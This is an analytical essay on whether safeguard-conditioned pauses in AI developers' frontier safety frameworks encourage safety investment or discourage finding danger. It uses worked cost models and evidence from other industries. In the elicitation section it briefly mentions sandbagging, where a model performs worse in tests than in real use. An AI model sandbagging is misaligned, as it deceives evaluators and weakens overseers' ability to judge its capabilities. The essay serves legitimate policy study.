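# Do Safeguard-Conditioned Pauses Make AI Developers Invest in Safety or Avoid Finding Danger?

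## How a safeguard-conditioned pause works

Under a safeguard-conditioned pause, a developer stops developing or releasing an AI model when the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability and the protections required at that level are missing. Since 2023, several leading AI developers have included this rule, or something close to it, in their published policies. The companies wrote these rules themselves, run most of the tests that could trigger a pause, and judge the results.

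A company in that position can avoid a pause in two ways. It can build safeguards early, so that they are ready if a test result is worrying. Or it can make a worrying result less likely by testing a little less and interpreting the scores a little more leniently. Which does the rule encourage?

The pause is based on an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. The capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A company publishes its thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in its frontier safety framework.

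### One model taken through the rule

Staff at a developer partway through training a large language model may worry that the finished model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. That worry does not trigger a pause by itself, so they first have to describe the threat specifically enough to test whether the model poses it.

Holden Karnofsky worked through a nearly identical case in a 2024 paper on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His amateur has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It then needs two kinds of safeguard. The released model must reliably withhold such advice, even from determined users.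 The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the refusals.

The developer then tests the model. The ideal test would ask amateurs to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group who had only textbooks and a search engine, but nobody can run that test. A developer can instead set people laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. It can also have human experts play the part of a future model and draw test questions from the transcripts. According to Karnofsky, most developers in 2024 used something much simpler, such as chemistry and biology questions that were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably cannot coach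 anybody through the real task, but passing them does not show that it can, so the developer then has to decide whether to pay for a better test.

Someone then has to judge the test results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and they report the results to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The scores do not decide the outcome alone, because the panel weighs them alongside everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were.

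If the developer finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it lists the ways the harm could happen, matches a safeguard to each (training the model to refuse, software that watches for suspicious requests, limits on who gets access) and has people try to break them. If the safeguards hold, the developer can release the model. If a tester easily gets the model to drop its refusals, the developer delays the release until it has better safeguards. Stricter versions of the rule also require it to stop training.

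### The choices left to the developer

In that story, the developer still decided how hard to test, how to interpret the result, and when to start work on the safeguards.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, for example by giving it tools, training it further on the task, or allowing it many attempts. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving afterwards. Karnofsky similarly pointed out that a model can look harmless, then show a dangerous ability once someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools. A model might also perform worse in tests than in real use,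 which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists this among the problems it is still studying.

So a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is absent, and how weak depends on the effort behind it. Some invented numbers may help. Say the developer starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that its model has the dangerous ability. Call that chance p, and let d be the probability that testing uncovers the ability if it is there. After a clean result, and assuming the tests never raise a false alarm, the remaining chance is

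p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

A thorough campaign, with d at 0.9, lowers the chance to about 5 percent, while a quick one, with d at 0.3, leaves it at about 26 percent, not much lower than where it started. Yet after either campaign, the developer can report that it did not find the capability. Under-elicitation is testing that fails to discover a model's real ability, whether intentionally or not. The minimum detection rate is the value of d for a developer that tests as little as it can.

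Developers have just as much discretion when they interpret the result. A high score can also mislead, because a model may have memorised similar problems from its training data, as Karnofsky pointed out, so a developer can have an honest reason to discount a bad result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an early warning level called an alert threshold. When a model reaches it, staff assess how close the model is to the dangerous level, and they may move the threshold if they judge that the model is still far from it. That is reasonable if they set the threshold in the wrong place, but a company that simply wanted to carry on would do the same, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

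Generous interpretation means resolving such doubts in favour of continuing, and it can apply to safeguards as well as scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so OpenAI decides how much is enough.

The last choice is when to start building safeguards. A developer that starts early may spend money and staff time on safeguards the model turns out not to need, but one that starts late has nothing ready when a test comes back positive. OpenAI commits to starting once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding. Google DeepMind applies some measures early where it thinks that appropriate, but it may not decide on the specific ones until a model reaches the threshold. Timing also changes the stakes of the other two choices, because a developer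 with finished safeguards loses little by finding danger, while one without them could lose months and so has more reason to hope for a clean result.

### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

The quick test left a 26 percent chance of danger, and whether the developer may continue depends on a small difference in the rule's wording. If the rule applies only when tests show the dangerous ability, work continues, because no test has shown it. If the rule applies whenever the developer cannot rule the ability out, 26 percent is presumably too high, so the model needs the safeguards. The thorough test, which left a 5 percent chance, might clear the model under either wording.

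A rule-out is a developer's judgement that a model has not reached a threshold. A precautionary designation means treating a model as past the threshold because the developer cannot rule it out. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, further testing had found that the model did have these capabilities.

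This difference greatly changes a developer's incentives. A company that does not know whether its model is dangerous may proceed under the first wording, but under the second it must either find out or build the safeguards.

The second wording still requires judgement. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, partly because later users may get more out of a model than its testers did. Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" rule would therefore cover almost every capable model. In practice someone, usually the developer, decides how much doubt is tolerable. A common approach is to add a buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it. The buffer moves the line to a safer place, but there is still a grey zone around it, where a developer can't show that a risk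 is low and can't convince others that it is high.

OpenAI has since proposed to shift the burden further onto developers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under such a rule, a developer has to justify continuing even if no test has come back positive. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, but by November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

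### Where the rule came from, and its exits

The idea took shape in 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Karnofsky to define and publicly argue for what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's first framework in May 2024. When Karnofsky's paper appeared later that year, sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar frameworks. He hoped the voluntary versions would serve as prototypes for regulation, and did not expect them to hold back a commercial race by themselves.

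METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, arguing in part that the old rule had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

The commitment had an escape clause from the start. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its lead to the least careful of them, so Karnofsky suggested letting a developer stop complying if someone not bound by the rules was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in the second version was much broader, as Williams and Freund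 point out. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

OpenAI attaches more conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system at one of OpenAI's threshold levels without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind compares its model with others as part of its ordinary decision about misuse, not under a separate clause in its rules for accepting risk. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are just as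 capable and have few protections.

A developer that expects to use one of these exits has less to fear from a positive test, so it has less reason to avoid finding danger, but also less reason to hurry the safeguards. It can also interpret its rivals' actions in its own favor to justify using the exit.

The table sets Anthropic's earlier policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, beside the latest versions of the other two frameworks.

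| | Anthropic, earlier policy (September 2023 to February 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of levels | AI Safety Levels (ASLs): numbered sets of safeguards, each tied to a level of capability | High and Critical | Tracked Capability Levels for significant harm, Critical Capability Levels for severe harm |
| Who decides | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees, and the board may reverse a decision | Responsibilities spread across the organisation; no named decision-maker |
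| What must stop without safeguards | Development and deployment | At High, deployment; at Critical, further development as well | External deployment; for the levels concerning AI research, high-risk internal use too |

The frameworks differ most in the bottom row. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it might "put on hold further deployment or development" if a model became too capable for its safeguards. The 2026 version requires protections against misuse only for external release, so the company may keep training the model and using it internally without them. It requires security for the weights for both external release and further development, but the company can decide that its existing measures are adequate, for example because they match what others apply to similar models.

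OpenAI's Critical level has the clearest requirement to stop, but development must halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the same framework requires sufficient safeguards during development, which is a stronger demand than specifying them. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work.

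A member of the research organisation GovAI observes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google DeepMind does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI is clearer about who decides. Its chief executive, or a designated person, can act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, accepts any remaining risk, makes the final decision to launch, and provides the resources for the safeguards.

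## Theory: when the rule speeds safeguards and when it discourages testing

Proponents and critics of these rules agree that a positive test result can cost a developer months of revenue. Proponents expected developers to respond by getting their safeguards ready before a halt, while critics expected them to look less hard for danger and to find more reasons to doubt any they found.

### The argument that a halt brings safeguards forward

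In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky made the supporters' case that the commitment leads a company to plan ahead. The company predicts when its models will reach the threshold and has to have the safeguards ready by then, so it must staff the teams that build them now. The commitment acts as a forcing function, a rule or public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

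He could cite Anthropic, which had said that several of its teams, including security and trust and safety, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard in time. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody knows how many people it would have hired without the rule.

Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top". If developers can sell powerful models only with strong protections, they compete on those protections, because a firm with a working safeguard can release its model while its rivals wait. A pause may also speed up work on safeguards directly. The people who would have trained or launched the next model have less to do, so their managers have a reason to move them onto the missing safeguards.

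Some supporters wanted the rule to influence more than the company that adopted it. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to pause under stated conditions, which would make good regulation easier to pass. In the discussion under his 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said his writing on these commitments had always relied more on policy action than on voluntary restraint. Anthropic's official announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a related hope that, on reaching an important threshold, the company would put safeguards on its own models and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. For a developer with that plan, finding danger has a benefit that offsets part of what it would lose in a halt.

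### The argument that it discourages looking

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) concludes that companies have commercial reasons to develop safety tests, but may prefer to write the tests themselves so that they can shape them, and may make them too easy to pass. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) cited a 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues of organisations that test AI models. They warned that, while testing remains voluntary, a race to the bottom could discourage developers from using strong testing methods. Williams and Freund report that by February 2026 Anthropic was making a version of the critics' argument about its own rule.

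A developer can avoid finding danger without falsifying anything. An in-house evaluation team knows that a finding will delay its colleagues' launch. Managers can give the team three weeks instead of eight, and a company that hires outside testers can choose inexperienced ones. An outsider would struggle to notice, because ordinary testing is weak too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out the models' full capabilities, and its argument doesn't assume bad motives.

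A developer that must halt only once someone has demonstrated danger can also keep asking for more proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a similar problem in public policy. They argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and they cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s as precedents.

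Some evidence on what companies publish fits the critics' argument. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four of thirteen companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. The index suggests this is because high capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk may invite lawsuits. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists similar deterrents to telling governments about test results, including leaks, damage to reputation and legal penalties. This evidence is about reporting, though, and a company could test thoroughly without publishing the results or sharing them with governments.

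Developers also have a selfish reason to test well. Elicitation often makes a model better at the tested task, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that a developer may learn from this how to improve its models in general.

In 2024 the newsletter Transformer shared the critics' suspicion but still favoured the rule. It backed if-then commitments as a way to avoid arguing over when dangerous abilities will arrive, but predicted that companies under competitive pressure would ignore their promises unless someone made them comply.

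### A worked example

A costly halt gives a developer a reason to build safeguards but also a reason to avoid finding danger. An invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, shows when each reason is stronger.

A developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance, p, that its new model has a dangerous capability. If the capability is there, hard testing finds it 90 percent of the time and light testing finds it 30 percent of the time. Call this detection rate q (the earlier example called it d, which is too easy to confuse with D below). The other quantities are:

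- D, the cost of a halt: 500 at first
- S, the cost of building safeguards ahead of time: 100
- h, the developer's own loss if it misses a danger: 100
- c, the extra cost of hard testing: 5

If the tests find the capability and the safeguards are ready, the developer turns them on and continues with no further loss. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer halts and loses D. The tests never raise a false alarm. The loss h covers only the developer's own losses, such as legal bills and lost customers. The harm to everybody else could be far larger, but a developer that considers only its own losses ignores it.

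| Choice | Expected loss | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test hard, build safeguards | c + S + p(1 − q)h | 108 | 108 |
| Test hard, do not build | c + pqD + p(1 − q)h | 143 | 278 |
| Test lightly, build safeguards | S + p(1 − q)h | 121 | 121 |
| Test lightly, do not build | pqD + p(1 − q)h | 66 | 111 |

In the bottom row, with D at 500, light testing has a 9 percent chance of finding the capability (0.3 × 0.3), and 9 percent of 500 is 45. It has a 21 percent chance of missing a capability that is there, and 21 percent of 100 is 21. The total is 66, well below the totals in the other three rows, so this developer tests lightly and builds no safeguards, as the critics predict.

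Two conditions produce that result. Building ahead pays only if S is less than pqD, the expected cost of being caught without safeguards. For a hard tester pqD is 135, so spending 100 on safeguards is a bargain. For a light tester it is only 45, because the tests will probably never find anything. And if the developer has no safeguards, harder testing pays only if

p × (gain in q) × (h − D) > c.

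The left side is negative whenever a halt is worse for the developer than a missed danger. Better tests would then only make a halt more likely.

If outsiders impose hard testing, the developer's expected loss is 108 with the safeguards and 143 without them, so it builds them. It would not have volunteered for hard testing, because that raises its expected loss from 66 to 108.

### When a harsher halt helps

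With D at 1,000, the supporters are right, because testing hard and building safeguards gives a loss of 108, slightly less than the 111 for doing neither. But either step alone increases the loss, to 121 for building safeguards while still testing lightly and to 278 for testing hard without safeguards. Once safeguards are in place, hard testing cuts the loss from misses by 18 and adds only 5, and safeguards reduce the loss by far more than they add if the company already tests hard. A company whose evaluation and safeguard teams plan separately might therefore do neither, even though doing both would lower its loss.

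The developer's response therefore changes direction as the cost of a halt rises. If a halt costs less than about 72, the developer tests hard but builds no safeguards, because finding danger costs it less than missing it. Between about 72 and 967, it tests lightly and builds no safeguards. Above 967, it tests hard and builds safeguards. Incentives are worst in the middle range, where a halt costs enough to discourage testing but not enough to justify building safeguards.

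All of this assumes that money can buy the safeguards in time. If it can't, the two rows that include building no longer apply, and at D = 1,000 the developer compares 111 for light testing with 278 for hard testing. If D doubles again, the comparison is 201 against 548. When building isn't an option, a harsher halt can only discourage testing. Some safeguards may be unattainable. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky, who came to think that only attainable targets work, regards the strictest security standard for model weights as impossible at present.

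The other thing that decides the outcome is the minimum detection rate, which the example has so far set at 30 percent. For a developer that does the minimum and builds nothing, the bottom row of the table simplifies to

30 + 0.3q(D − 100).

If light testing finds nothing, q is zero and the loss is 30 whatever D is, so even the threat of a bankrupting halt would not change the company's choice. For testing hard and building safeguards to be the company's best option, at a loss of 108, the minimum detection rate has to be at least 65 percent when D is 500, 29 percent when D is 1,000, and 5 percent when D is 5,000. A severe halt can therefore make up for weak minimum testing, but not for testing that never finds anything.

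The example assumes that one model bears the whole cost of the safeguards, but Karnofsky pointed out that many threats call for similar protections, such as strong security for the weights. If two models shared the cost equally, S would be 50 for each, and testing hard and building would cost 58. That is less than 66, so the developer would build even with D at 500. Reusing safeguards is probably the best reason to think the supporters' argument holds more widely than these numbers suggest.

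Another assumption in the example is that the developer switches the safeguards on only after a finding, perhaps because they irritate customers by refusing innocent requests. A developer might instead leave them on regardless, which is roughly what a precautionary designation involves. If the safeguards worked perfectly, the developer would lose nothing from a missed danger, so building them would cost 100 with light testing and 105 with hard testing. With D at 500, neither building safeguards nor testing hard would still be cheapest, at 66. With D at 1,000, doing neither would cost 111, so the developer would build the safeguards and skip the hard tests. Society would then be protected without learning whether the model needed the safeguards.

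### Doubting a result works like a weaker test

A developer that tests thoroughly can still dismiss what it finds. Suppose it accepts a positive result only one time in three and otherwise blames memorised answers or an unrealistic task. Its effective detection rate drops from 90 percent to 30 percent, the same as a light tester's. With D at 500 and no safeguards, its expected loss is 71, which is the light tester's 66 plus the 5 that the thorough tester spent on the tests.

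This undermines the earlier conclusion that imposed testing makes the developer build safeguards. If outsiders require hard tests but let the company interpret the results, the company can read them generously and pay 71 instead of 108, and real danger gets through as often as before. In this example, generous interpretation can therefore fully replace under-elicitation, except that the company pays for tests it then ignores.

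Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to effective testing. Staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. They may even add new tests to support it, and these distort the overall estimate of how dangerous the system is. Bova and colleagues describe this problem in words and don't measure how often it happens.

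Dismissing a positive result, however, leaves a record that a court or journalist may later find, while skipping a test usually doesn't. If a danger the developer dismissed would cost it more than about 306, compared with 100 for a danger it never noticed, building the safeguards is cheaper than explaining results away. But a developer worried about leaving such records also has more reason to test lightly in the first place.

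### Staff, reputation and rivals

At real companies, many of the people who test AI models took the job because they fear what the models could do. Their conscience raises h, the loss from a missed danger. With D at 500, h has to rise from 100 to about 333 before testing hard and building safeguards becomes the company's best choice. It doesn't have to exceed the loss from the halt, because safeguards remove that loss.

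But people can protect their conscience by not finding out. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews behavioural economics research on this. In variants of the dictator game, where one person divides money with another, Dana and colleagues (2007) found that players used uncertainty about the effects of their choice as an excuse to act selfishly while still looking fair, which the researchers called "moral wiggle room". Other researchers found that deliberately avoiding information can help people keep a good opinion of themselves. If testers behave similarly, conscience should restrain generous interpretation more than under-elicitation, since an employee who would never hide a positive result might be comfortable agreeing to a shorter list of tests.

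An employee who objects also needs some protection, because managers can otherwise discount the objection. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted that AI companies' employees and contracted evaluators had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

A developer's concern for its reputation can either discourage testing or encourage safeguards. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* observes that failing a safety evaluation may harm a company's reputation, which makes finding danger more damaging to the company. Williams and Freund, however, think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. That would make finding danger less damaging. They also think Anthropic's pause commitment raised the stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards,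 because the release would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. But the public can punish a broken promise only if it knows that the condition for the pause has been met, so a developer that never finds the danger won't visibly break its promise.

Rivals make a halt more expensive, since customers can leave during it. This could help in the example, where raising D from 500 to 1,000 moves the developer from doing neither to doing both. But rivals also make hard testing more expensive, because someone else may release first during each extra week of tests. With D at 1,000, testing hard and building beats doing neither by only 3, so doing neither would win again if the extra cost of hard testing rose from 5 to more than 8. A developer in a close race also has less time to finish its safeguards, which brings it nearer to the case where a halt can only discourage testing.

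An escape clause weakens the effect of rivalry. Suppose a halt would mean a loss of 1,000, and the developer sees an even chance of avoiding it by pointing to a less careful competitor. The expected loss from a finding drops to 500, and the developer goes back to testing lightly and building no safeguards. Williams and Freund see a further problem with Anthropic's clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

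### Older economics of testing and disclosure

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied a similar problem, in which a seller can privately test a product before selling it. Buyers can't see whether the seller tested, but the seller can prove a result by showing it. If the law doesn't require disclosure, buyers take silence as bad news, because a seller with good results would show them. Claiming not to have tested doesn't help, because a seller with bad results would claim the same. The seller therefore tests and discloses the results.

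If a law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, a seller that obeys the law and stays silent must have none. Buyers then stop assuming the worst, and the seller may prefer not to test. A duty to disclose can therefore leave buyers with less information than they would have without it.

A safeguard-conditioned pause has the same weakness if the public accepts "we did not find it" as an honest statement of ignorance. This argument assumes that buyers can't observe the testing. If outsiders could see how hard a developer had looked, a light test that found nothing would not reassure them.

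Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) models sellers whose testing costs differ and examines whether less testing is bad. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers test too much, because they can advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones, knowing that buyers can't tell a silent seller from one who never tested. A duty to disclose removes that advantage, so sellers test less, which Shavell thought was often an improvement. Sellers still test when buyers can use the information, for instance to repair a fault in time, because buyers will pay more for a product they know how to use well.

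His reassurance doesn't carry over to dangerous AI capabilities. It depends on buyers paying the seller for the value of the information, but most of the people a developer protects by finding a dangerous capability are not its customers. In the example, h therefore counts only the developer's own loss.

Louis Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), studied people who know they have broken a rule. Suppose an offender has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The authorities can offer a fine of $100,000, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses. Offenders then confess, the deterrent stays about the same, and the authorities no longer have to investigate those who came forward. The principle is that offenders should expect to lose no more by reporting than by staying silent. A pause can easily violate this principle. In the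 example, a developer without safeguards loses 500 if it acknowledges the danger and 100 if it doesn't.

Kaplow and Shavell assumed that offenders know what they did. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico dropped that assumption in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), which makes their work the closest of the four to the AI case. In their model, firms must inspect themselves to learn whether they are breaking environmental rules, and then fix what they find. The regulator wants them to do both, but a firm that expects its own audit to be used against it has less reason to carry one out. Penalties suited to a firm that already knows of its violation can be wrong for one that must first decide whether to look. As a remedy, they examine leniency for firms that audit themselves, an approach that regulators have tried and researchers have measured in other industries.

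### How tests miss a threshold

The example treats q as a single number. Bova and colleagues derive it from the tests themselves. They put danger on one scale, from 0 to 10, and give the tests at each point on it a sensitivity, r, which describes how readily they detect a system that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Since there are no false alarms, the estimate can't exceed the system's true level. If the threshold is y* and the true level is y, the chance of missing the crossing is

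exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The chance of a miss therefore depends on the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's real ability. Tests below the threshold don't change that chance, but they help people see the danger approaching.

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. When each set's sensitivity was constant along the whole scale, the weaker set had slightly less than a 10 percent chance of missing the threshold crossing altogether. It detected the crossing about 1.5 steps late on average, against 0.5 for the stronger set. They then cut the sensitivity sharply above level 6, as if nobody had paid for harder tests. The weaker set now missed the crossing 40 percent of the time and the stronger one about 10 percent. When they moved the threshold beyond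 the point where sensitivity dropped, both sets missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

A developer could thus run good tests for years and still have a very low detection rate where detection matters most, because it never wrote the hardest tests. The results also suggest that the one-off example is slightly too pessimistic, because a developer that releases a series of increasingly capable models has several chances to detect danger, provided its tests extend far enough past the threshold.

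Bova and colleagues also simulated competition. Spending on new tests starts high and falls quickly as the rewards for faster development grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look sound. Then the systems outgrow the tests, and the chance of detecting the crossing drops sharply. The researchers assumed this fall in spending, based on earlier work on technology races, so the simulation shows what would happen if developers neglected testing, but not whether they will. The simulated developers also lose nothing by finding danger, which leaves out the incentive the critics worry about most.

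### Paying the people who look

An earlier model, from Bova, Di Stefano and Han's *Both Eyes Open* (2023), does give the people who look for danger an incentive. In it, AI companies must hire private regulators to check their safety practices. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, this costs 1 unit and lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. The companies see the regulator's choice, then decide whether to develop safely or cut corners and move faster. Regulators and companies tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

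Paying regulators a bounty of, say, 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep them investing. Companies behave well when a capable regulator is watching, so that regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while one that doesn't invest breaks even. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator the 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. A capable regulator whose presence deters companies from cutting corners ends up with 0.2 units, and a lazy one with nothing. Most regulators eventually invest. But when companies cut corners whichever regulator is watching, even a capable regulator misses too many of them to cover its costs, so the market can take a long time to improve.

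The scheme depends on the government eventually learning what a regulator missed, but the first sign of a dangerous AI capability may be that somebody has used it.

A developer's own testers have less incentive to find danger than regulators who are paid a bounty. Under a safeguard-conditioned pause, the testers earn nothing extra for a finding, and their employer loses money from it if safeguards aren't in place. For regulators, Bova and colleagues suggest penalising missed dangers instead of rewarding detection, which corresponds to raising h in the worked example. They also found that, with their settings, companies' behaviour matched society's interests most closely at a detection rate of about 60 percent. Higher rates made companies slow down even where the risk was too small to justify it.

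### Newer models of safety spending

Two more recent models cover how much companies spend on safety under regulation. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general AI system and specialists adapt it for particular uses, while a regulator sets a minimum level of safety investment for either or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, because the general developer can leave more of the safety work to them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds competition among the specialists and bargaining between firms, and the effect disappears. That paper attributes the earlier result partly to a simplified assumption about costs, so the effect looks too fragile to rely on.

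Neither model settles the dispute over safeguard-conditioned pauses. In both, companies choose and pay for safety directly. They don't have to test a product to learn that it is dangerous, so they never have to decide whether to test.

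## Field studies from other industries

The worked example shows when a costly finding would discourage a developer from looking, but it uses invented numbers. Other industries have had similar rules for decades, and economists have measured what landowners, banks and factories did when bad news about their own property or business would cost them money.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

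The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in the pine forests of the American South, usually in trees more than 70 years old. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids landowners from killing an endangered animal or damaging its habitat. Landowners may cut their timber freely until the woodpeckers arrive, but must then keep enough pine forest for the birds, which under the 1985 federal guidelines meant 60 to 300 acres per colony. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

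An owner can legally avoid all this by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract the birds. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that this "scorched earth" technique gave them the highest level of assurance.

Lueck and Michael modelled the decision in one line. An owner cuts early if

g × d × L > C,

where g is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, d is the chance that the government then detects them, L is the loss from the restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting before the best time. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the restrictions would cost $100,000 and early cutting $5,000. The owner then cuts once the combined chance of arrival and detection exceeds 5 percent. Better detection by the government makes early cutting more attractive.

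To test the model, they used 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. All the plots had pines that might one day house woodpeckers. They counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and checked whether owners with more colonies nearby cut their timber more often, allowing for its age, species and value.

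Landowners with more colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees, though not by a huge amount. With no colonies within 15 miles, a 50-year-old stand had an estimated 44.1 percent chance of being cut during the period. With 171 colonies, the average in the counties where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent. Owners in those counties also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in places with few birds did. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans drastically, rather than everyone cutting slightly early. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, began cutting his trees when they were 40 years old instead of 80.

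Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. In the Sandhills, the birds' stronghold in the state, the estimated loss was enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest that saved. The study therefore shows that the rule caused avoidance, but not that the birds would have been better off without the rule.

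Even the evidence of avoidance has weak points. Woodpecker colonies within five miles had no statistically clear effect, perhaps because restrictions already prevented some nearby owners from cutting. The places with large numbers of woodpeckers were mostly in the Sandhills, so something else about that region might explain part of the difference.

Other studies mostly agree. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang separately found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did. Michael (1998), in an earlier paper also called *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found this response among industrial landowners but not other private owners. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the Act, counted four studies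 in which the Act's incentives harmed habitat on private land.

Lueck and Michael (2004), the most useful follow-up, again found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then, woodpeckers cost landowners much less. In 1992 the government drafted rules that halved the acreage an owner had to protect per colony, and in 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor, under which an owner who protects the existing woodpeckers faces no further restrictions if more arrive. The timing fits the theory that people do less to avoid a finding when its consequences are milder, although other things may also have changed between the decades.

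Some avoidance continued. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, felling mature pines after officials announced that they were mapping habitat there. The residents feared that building land, which can be worth far more than timber, would lose value.

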